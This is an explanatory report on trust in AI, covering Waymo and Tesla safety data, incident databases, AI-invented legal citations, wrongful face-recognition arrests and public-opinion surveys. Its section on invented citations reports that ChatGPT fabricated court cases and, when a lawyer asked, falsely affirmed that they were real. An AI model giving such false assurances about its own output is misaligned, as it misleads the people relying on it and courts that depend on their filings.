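People can judge AI suggestions independently without rejecting the right ones. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions and lost no accuracy when the suggestions were right. They seem to have judged each suggestion by what they could see in the image, whereas the security professionals discounted nearly every suggestion.

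### Trusting people less because they use AI

Doubts about AI can also make people distrust those who use it. Lucau and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that others no longer see the person as doing the job in the proper way. Other researchers have found similar losses of trust in news, but mixed results in advertising. The samples came from the US, the Netherlands and the UK.

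A client who thinks AI improves reports can still have good reason to trust a consultant less for using it, though some of this distrust may be algorithm aversion. Suppose half of all consultants are careful. Without AI, careful consultants write a good report 90 percent of the time and careless ones 30 percent, so a good report makes it 75 percent likely that its writer is careful. With AI, careless consultants write a good report 80 percent of the time and careful ones still 90 percent, so that likelihood falls to 53 percent. The report is as good as before, but it is weaker evidence that the consultant will check the figures next time.

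That reasoning justifies doubt about anyone who might have used AI, whether or not they say so. If most consultants use AI, one who doesn't mention it has probably used it too, and one who discloses it has at least been honest. A large penalty for disclosure is then hard to defend, and it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI.

### How safe are driverless cars?

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of the public fearing a system with a good record. (Driver-assistance systems, which need a human ready to take over, have the opposite problem, in that drivers rely on them too much.) Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have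 been over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

The calculation compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a human rate of 3.77. Waymo's rate comes from reports the company must file with the federal government. For the human rate, Waymo starts with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same places, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Finally, it raises the human rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

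Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they affect the result. Without the last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent instead of 82. The human rate also varies by city, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. The gap between Waymo's 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and its 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles is therefore due more to the human benchmarks than to how its cars perform.

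An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo's own analysis, however, finds its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The institute's study covered only about 50 million miles, so its results need not match Waymo's. Both found that Waymo crashes much less than people do, but the size of the advantage in a given city is less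 certain.

Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. US drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles should produce only about three, too few to compare confidently. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Sober drivers in new cars are harder to beat, and Waymo acknowledges that the mileage data needed to compare against them do not exist.

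### How much safer do people want them to be?

In an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and only 13 percent said they would trust one. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) asked 499 people which levels of traffic risk they would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable.

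Four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 percent less risk. If we apply that standard to crashes, Waymo's cars meet it on the company's own figures (5.6 times as safe) but not on the institute's (3.2 times as safe). Answers from 2019 about hypothetical cars may not predict how people treat real ones, and Waymo's riders have evidently accepted them already.

It may be reasonable to demand that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers. Starr found that people accept far greater risks when they choose them, and a pedestrian has not chosen to share the road with a driverless car. Careful drivers also have more to lose than average drivers by letting the car drive. However, people tend to overrate their own judgement, as Logg's participants did when weighing an algorithm's estimates against their own, so many who think they are careful drivers will be wrong.

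Waiting until driverless cars are much safer than human drivers can also lead to more deaths, because people keep dying in crashes in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled US road deaths over several decades, comparing a policy that allowed driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Under nearly all the assumptions they tried, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands.

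Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars could do a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 80 percent safer would save 3,200. Each year of waiting loses those lives, unless the delay makes the later cars safer or persuades more people to use them. Starting early looks even better if the cars improve with driving experience.

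In the first year of the early policy, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would still be involved in 3,600 deaths. Everyone would hear about those deaths, but nobody could identify the 400 people who survived because of the cars. If the public reacted as the participants in Dietvorst's experiments did to the model's mistakes, it might reject driverless cars for years, and introducing them early could lead to more deaths overall than waiting. This argument for delay is much weaker for cars that are already several times as safe as human drivers, since they would crash less often and each year of delay would leave more preventable deaths.

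### What does a good average leave out?

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

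Similar incidents had occurred in May, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that they continued despite corrective action. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. The company said it was working with state officials to resume them.

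The freeway ban may not be a case of algorithm aversion, with officials punishing a safe system for a few visible errors. Waymo's crash figures are weak evidence about freeways because the human benchmark excludes them. The figures also count only crashes, so they omit incidents in which a car drives among construction workers without hitting anyone.

Driverless cars can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of driving into a closed road on a given night. On a typical night, about one will do it. Suppose also that 1,000 driverless cars share software that misreads closures on one night in 1,000 because of an unusual arrangement of signs. The average is still one car per night, but years pass without a case and then all 1,000 cars drive in on the same night. Real failures are less extreme, but a shared fault would be expected to send several cars,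 say three, into the same closure, which would be an odd coincidence among independent drivers.

California's response was also narrow. The bar left Waymo free to operate on city streets, where its record is strong, and will end when the company shows it has fixed the problem. It may still do some harm, since people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now travel by other means, which nobody has shown to be safer. The department accepted that unknown risk rather than a known fault that earlier fixes had failed to remove. That seems defensible for a few months, but would be less so if the bar remained after Waymo had solved the problem.

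### Which mistake is more common?

Two large reviews from 2025 pooled experiments on whether people prefer humans or AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary) when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task did not require personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation.

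MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people are reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it does both at least as well as humans, because they want someone to treat them as individuals. They tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. Views of the same system can also depend on a person's role. A recruiter may see sorting CVs as routine work that suits AI, while the applicants feel that it is about them personally.

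*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a smaller average preference for humans, about a fifth of a standard deviation, across 76,142 participants. The preference was stronger in transport and public safety than in business, which suggests that people are warier when lives are at stake. It was also weaker in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, so older findings of widespread aversion are a poor guide to how people see AI now.

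People are not always hostile to AI that makes decisions about them. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in typical cases, especially if it offered some practical advantage. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided. Many became more favourable to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds, and some of those may have had reasons for refusal unrelated to reliability. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

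Berger and colleagues' pooled decisions show how often people reject correct advice, which preferences do not. By the averages given earlier, in 100 typical cases people keep a wrong answer about 14 times when only the AI is right, and switch to the AI's wrong answer about three times when only they are right. In those experiments, people missed nearly five times as many right answers by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice.

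Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, by contrast, followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason is that they could ask the chatbot before working out an answer, whereas people in advice experiments usually answer first and then have an opinion to defend. The experiments also differ in their tasks and in how persuasive the AI was, so the order may not explain the whole difference in results. If it explains much of it, radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result are more likely to reject a correct result, but less likely to follow a wrong one, than those who see the result first.

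## What do records of AI incidents show about misplaced trust?

Experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. Outside the laboratory, most evidence of misplaced trust comes from records of things that went wrong, such as news stories, crash reports and court rulings. These records show the harm that misplaced trust can cause. How cases get into the records determines whether they also show how common it is.

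### How do cases get into the records?

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* introduced it to help developers learn from past failures, which the field had no central place to record. Anyone is invited to submit a case, even if they doubt that it qualifies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it held more than 750 incidents.

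Editors of the AI Incident Database decide what to include using the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They require evidence of a specific event, and of harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not judge whether every allegation is true.

Under these rules, a chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count as an incident if nobody relied on it. If a chatbot invents a case in a lawyer's draft, the error may be recorded if the lawyer files the draft, but not if the lawyer notices the case and deletes it first.

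The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. According to the OECD, an AI system searches more than a million news stories a day, from 150,000 sources, for incidents and sorts them by country, severity and type of harm. What the monitor records therefore depends on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can grow because the harm is spreading or because editors have become more interested in it.

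Crash reports depend less on the press, because US law requires them. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, covers automated driving systems, which need no human driver, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Companies must report certain crashes involving vehicles with either system, including any that kill someone or send someone to hospital. Since June 2025, they no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, unless they have different information about it.

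Even when the law requires companies to report crashes, the records cannot be complete, because a company can only report the crashes it learns about. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data will tend to report more of their crashes than one that waits to hear from owners.

A report that a system was in use also does not show that the system was at fault. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

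### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to be ready to take over at any moment. In April 2024 NHTSA closed a nearly three-year investigation into whether drivers were staying ready. Newsio's *Federal regulator finds Tesla Autopilot has ‘critical safety gap’* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 956 crashes and found that a safety gap in Autopilot had contributed to at least 467, 13 of them fatal. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes the driver had at least five seconds (about 440 feet at 60 miles per hour) to brake or steer away and did not do so in time.

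In these crashes, Autopilot failed to deal with a hazard, and so did the driver, who was supposed to be watching for such failures. NHTSA concluded that Tesla let people use Autopilot very freely but had only a "weak driver engagement system" to keep them attentive, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. InsideEVs reports that in older Teslas, an orange jammed into the steering wheel could register as a driver's hands. According to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers' steering more than competing systems did, and thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving.

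The crash data alone do not prove that the drivers over-trusted Autopilot, because people look at their phones in ordinary cars too. Separating over-trust from distraction would require comparing how attentive the same drivers are with and without the system. But a driver who expects the car to handle hazards has less reason to watch the road, and a system that seldom checks the driver's attention does little to correct that expectation.

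Tesla had already recalled every model equipped with Autopilot in December 2023. In its filing, the company acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and its remedy was a software update with more effective warnings. The Washington Times (2024) reports that when NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into the effect of this recall.

California's regulators also blamed the marketing, accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the Autopilot name by not objecting for years. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. Tesla later stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

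In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

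Tesla appealed. In July 2026, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the award or cut the punitive part to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Whatever the court decides, the 33 percent is a judgement about responsibility, not a measure of how much Tesla's design or advertising raised McGee's trust.

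### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The lawyers erred by checking the cases with the system that had invented them instead of looking them up.

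Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It excludes fake citations that no court has discussed. The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

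The total has more than tripled in 11 months, but the rate of new cases may be slowing. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Part of it may come from delay, because courts take time to rule on a filing and Charlotin then has to find the ruling. The mix of errors may also be changing. A model that no longer invents cases can still cite a real case for a point the case does not support, which is harder to notice.

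Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases, of which 64 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers or law firms.

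Too much trust may not be the main problem for people without a lawyer. Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they cannot get one. Like the student with no other help at 2 AM, they may doubt the chatbot and use it anyway. They may also not know where to look up a case.

Lawyers have fewer excuses, but many work under pressure. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases up to October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half of these 129 were lawyers practising alone, and another 40 percent were firms of two to 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and too little support, which AI tools are supposed to relieve. But small practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would make up much of any such list even if they were as careful as everyone else.

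Marketing probably encouraged some of the trust. Pfefferkorn describes research by her Stanford colleagues into legal research tools whose makers claimed the tools avoided or eliminated hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the error rates from that research as 17 to 33 percent. The tools may have improved since, but court orders still mention them. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the US entries involving lawyers name the tool. About half of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that banned only ChatGPT would still be at risk.

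Some errors also got past the people deciding the case. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, Georgia's highest court threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. Judges who assume that lawyers have checked their citations can be misled when the lawyers haven't.

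The penalties vary widely. In the entries from April and May 2026, courts mostly warned people without lawyers. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers led to a professional sanction, and that the median monetary penalty was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the claims they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each, adding that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor measure of how carelessly someone trusted AI, because courts also punish what people do after the mistake comes to light.

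### Arrests after false face matches

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often a blurred frame from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs, such as those from driving licences. The software typically returns the faces that look most similar, and it can do so even if the suspect is not in the collection. If it wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000, a search of a million photographs will produce about ten false matches.

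Partnership on AI's announcement of the incident database mentioned a wrongful arrest from 2019. The best-known case is from January 2020, when Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search had matched a poor security image with an old driving licence photograph of him. Police then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

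The software returned a false match, which is to be expected with a poor image, and the detectives then wrongly treated the line-up as confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor very likely picked him for the same reason. A useful check would have relied on evidence other than his appearance, such as where he was at the time of the theft.

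The document reporting the face match warned the detectives that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. They arrested Williams anyway, much as students in Skitka's experiments followed wrong prompts despite warnings. Detroit had no effective rule requiring independent evidence. When the city settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed to pay him $300,000 and to forbid arrests based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

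At least eight such wrongful arrests in the US were publicly known by early 2025. The true number may be higher, because a defendant may never learn that the case against them began with a face-recognition search.

### What is missing from the records?

The most obvious gap in these records is that they don't count the times people used AI and nothing went wrong. Suppose courts find 1,000 faulty filings in a year. That would be an alarming 1 percent of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but 0.01 percent of ten million, and at that rate AI could be doing less harm than lawyers' ordinary carelessness. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

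It is very hard to measure how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes research that used filings from Charlotin's database to calibrate AI detectors. The research found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Paraphrasing can also fool detectors. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which it cut detection from 70.3 to 4.6 percent.

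*Pro Se Automation*, which covers about 4.6 million US federal civil cases, finds that the share filed by people without a lawyer was steady at about 11 percent for years, then rose to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. If AI helped cause that increase, we should expect more invented citations even if each chatbot is as accurate as before. The number of faulty filings can rise even while the error rate falls. For example, if AI-assisted filings triple while faulty ones double, each AI-assisted filing is a third less likely to be faulty.

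The same problem affects the other two cases. Calculating a crash rate from NHTSA's 467 Autopilot crashes requires the number of miles driven on Autopilot, and a fair comparison also requires the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads, as in the studies of Waymo. Police forces rarely publish how many facial recognition searches they run or how many lead to the right person.

Even a perfect count of AI use would not be enough to measure trust, because the records mostly cover one of four possible outcomes:

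| | The person follows the AI | The person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | Recorded if someone notices the harm and reports it | Rarely recorded, because the error did no harm |
| The AI is right | Not recorded, because nothing went wrong | Almost never recorded, even if harm follows |

Calculating the over-reliance rate requires both cells in the first row. We would expect nearly everyone in a database to have failed to check the AI if people rarely check, but also if they check almost every time and only the exceptions cause harm.

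The first cell is incomplete too, since some errors are much easier to notice than others. An invented citation is unusually easy to catch because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look it up and can clearly tell whether it exists. If a chatbot misreads a lease and the tenant moves out without a dispute, no opponent will point out the mistake, and the tenant may never discover it. Easy detection may therefore explain the large number of citation cases as much as bad legal research does.

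Incident records almost never include harm from rejecting a good AI system. The AI Incident Database requires that an AI system helped cause the harm, which rules out harm that occurred because a system wasn't used. If a tired driver turns off a working lane-keeping system and drifts off the road, the police record an ordinary crash. If a clinic refuses a reliable screening tool and misses a cancer the tool would have found, the patient is diagnosed late and has no reason to connect the delay with AI. To find this kind of harm, researchers have to compare similar people with and without the system, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

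## Does public opinion follow the reliability of AI?

Opinion surveys include people who rarely appear in incident records, such as those who refuse to use AI and those who use it without trouble. But surveys do not test the AI systems themselves, so to find out whether opinion follows reliability, we have to compare people's answers with separate evidence of how well AI does the tasks they were asked about.

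### More use, little approval

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49 percent use chatbots such as ChatGPT. In August 2024, 33 percent said they had ever used one. The 2024 figure includes people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so use has probably grown by more than the two figures suggest.

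Yet only 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one. People were less pessimistic about the effect on their own lives, which 23 percent expected to be positive and 31 percent negative.

One might guess that the users approve of AI and everyone else disapproves, but the age groups do not fit that pattern:

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on society | Expect a negative effect on society |
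|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |

Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as people over 65 to use chatbots, but they are no more likely to expect good from AI and much more likely to expect harm. Use and approval sometimes go together. Asian Americans use chatbots the most, at 70 percent, and are the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, though only 30 percent of them expect it to be positive.

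Most users think chatbots help them. In the same survey, 61 percent of users said chatbots made them more productive and 9 percent said less productive, while 58 percent felt better informed and 10 percent worse informed. People can find a chatbot useful at work and expect AI to harm society without contradicting themselves, just as they can value their own cars and wish there were less traffic. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports a similar split in Britain, where half of people use AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust.

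Pew also asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Sixty percent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 percent cited concern about their personal information, and 45 percent did not trust chatbots to give accurate information. Not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for 29 percent, and fear of being judged was one for 3 percent. Since 51 percent of adults are non-users, about 23 percent of all adults avoid chatbots and give inaccuracy as a major reason. More accurate answers might persuade some of them to use chatbots, but many will have other reasons not to.

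People who use AI do not always judge it carefully. A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG found that 58 percent of employees used AI at work regularly or fairly regularly and 53 percent trusted it for work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It also found that 66 percent of employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent said that AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

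The 66 percent figure counts people rather than wrong outputs, so it is not an over-reliance rate. Someone who once sent an unchecked email counts the same as someone who never checks anything. The figure does suggest that people often rely on AI without anyone finding out whether the reliance was justified, which makes it harder for opinion to follow reliability.

### What does a trust question measure?

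Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust AI may think its answers are wrong. They may also have reasons unrelated to its reliability, such as fear for their job or privacy, or dislike of the companies that make it.

Some common fears about AI depend on it being reliable. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 percent, followed by "cognitive dependency", at 56 percent. An AI that could not keep accounts would be little threat to a bookkeeper's job, and people are more likely to stop thinking for themselves if the AI is usually right. We should therefore expect some worries to grow as AI improves.

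People's hopes for AI can also rest on this assumption. In the same survey, 48 percent ranked curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three.

The public's pessimism about AI does not seem to come mainly from underestimating current AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff, who were asked mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do later. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with only 39 percent of the public. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

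This agreement makes it hard to blame public worry on ignorance of what AI can do now, although both groups could be wrong. But among people who used AI at work, 26 percent of the public and 59 percent of staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Some of that gap is probably because staff at an AI company do a lot of programming, which AI does well.

A wider group of experts is much more hopeful than the public about some subjects and hardly more hopeful about others. The *AI Index* sets out a 2024 Pew comparison of 5,410 US adults with 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences:

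| Expect AI to have a positive effect on | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

The experts may have been right about medicine because they knew more about the technology, or too hopeful because their careers depend on it. Neither explains why they were almost as pessimistic as everyone else about elections. A likely reason is that AI can harm an election by working well, for example by producing convincing propaganda cheaply.

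Users of AI complain more about reliability. Anthropic also studied 80,508 Claude users, whose main concerns were unreliability, job loss and reduced autonomy, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Survey of 80,508 Users Reveals AI's Dual Perception*. This study was global and the survey of 52,000 was American, so the samples differ in more than experience with AI. Still, it makes sense that people who use a chatbot every day notice its mistakes, while people who mostly read about AI in the news think first of its effect on jobs.

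Many people also trust the makers of AI less than they trust AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes this pattern in surveys from both sides of the Atlantic. The *AI Index* includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 55 percent trusted AI not to discriminate but 48 percent trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Because these are also different tasks, the seven-point gap doesn't mean much by itself. But opinions of the leading companies can be very low. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 percent who trusted independent experts. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that about three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of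 the AI giants.

Confidence in the government's handling of AI seems to depend heavily on politics. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, that share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats. Both parties' supporters had access to the same AI, and the obvious change over that period was that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025.

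Even questions about a single field can mix these concerns. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. Twelve percent wanted AI to have no part in translating for patients, compared with 46 percent for deciding insurance claims, and 5 percent would let it decide claims alone. It seems unlikely that so many people have compared AI's accuracy at the two tasks. They may suspect that an insurer would set up the system to refuse their claims, though the survey did not collect their reasons.

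Combining such answers into a single score loses most of this information. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that AI scored 42 out of 100 on an index built from six statements put to more than 7,300 US adults in October 2026. People expected AI to help economic growth but not jobs. The index could therefore fall because people had come to expect either more or less capable AI.

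### Trust and accuracy in the same field

A fairer test compares people's opinion of AI at one task with its performance on that task. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, assessed how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. The BBC also reported that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

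The two figures don't show whether people's trust was too high or too low, because one is a share of people and the other a share of answers. Even if everyone in Britain knew that one answer in five contained a major inaccuracy, someone who wanted a rough idea of the football results might say that they trusted AI, while someone who wanted to know whether a medicine had been withdrawn might say that they didn't. Both would be right about how reliable AI was. The share of people who said they trusted it could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on how many errors they were willing to put up with.

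A survey could avoid this problem by asking people how many answers out of ten they expect to be wrong. Skitka's students made such an estimate when they guessed what share of events the flight aid announced. National polls about AI rarely ask for one.

The journalists' standards may also differ from the public's. A missing source counts against an answer in their test, but a reader who only wants to know who won an election may not care. Public broadcasters have a stake in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers. The test used the versions of the assistants available in mid-2025, so the error rates are out of date. Gottfried and colleagues found in a February 2026 survey that 13 percent of US adults used chatbots to get news.

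In a poll by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC before the US midterm elections in November 2026, 21 percent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

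Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the website. If the seven chatbots answered equal numbers of questions, the four not named here were wrong about 7 percent of the time on average. No single level of trust in "AI" could suit both those four and a chatbot that was wrong a third of the time. Pollsters would have to ask about each product separately, and voters would need to know that the products differ.

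The poll and the test also cover different tasks. The 21 percent were relying on AI, or meant to, for questions such as what a candidate thinks about housing, while the test measured answers to questions such as the deadline for registering to vote. A chatbot might describe the candidate's views correctly and still get the deadline wrong. Relying on AI for deadlines makes sense only if it is highly accurate, because a wrong answer can keep someone from voting and the official website is usually easy to check.

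Programmers should be among the best judges of AI, because they can often check within minutes whether its code works. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent in 2024. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43 to 33 percent, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31 to 46 percent.

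Programmers can have good reason to use a tool they distrust. If a draft takes a minute to generate and five minutes to test, and writing the code by hand takes an hour, the tool saves time even if half the drafts fail. A programmer who uses it for every task, but tests all its output before trusting it, may be relying on it an appropriate amount.

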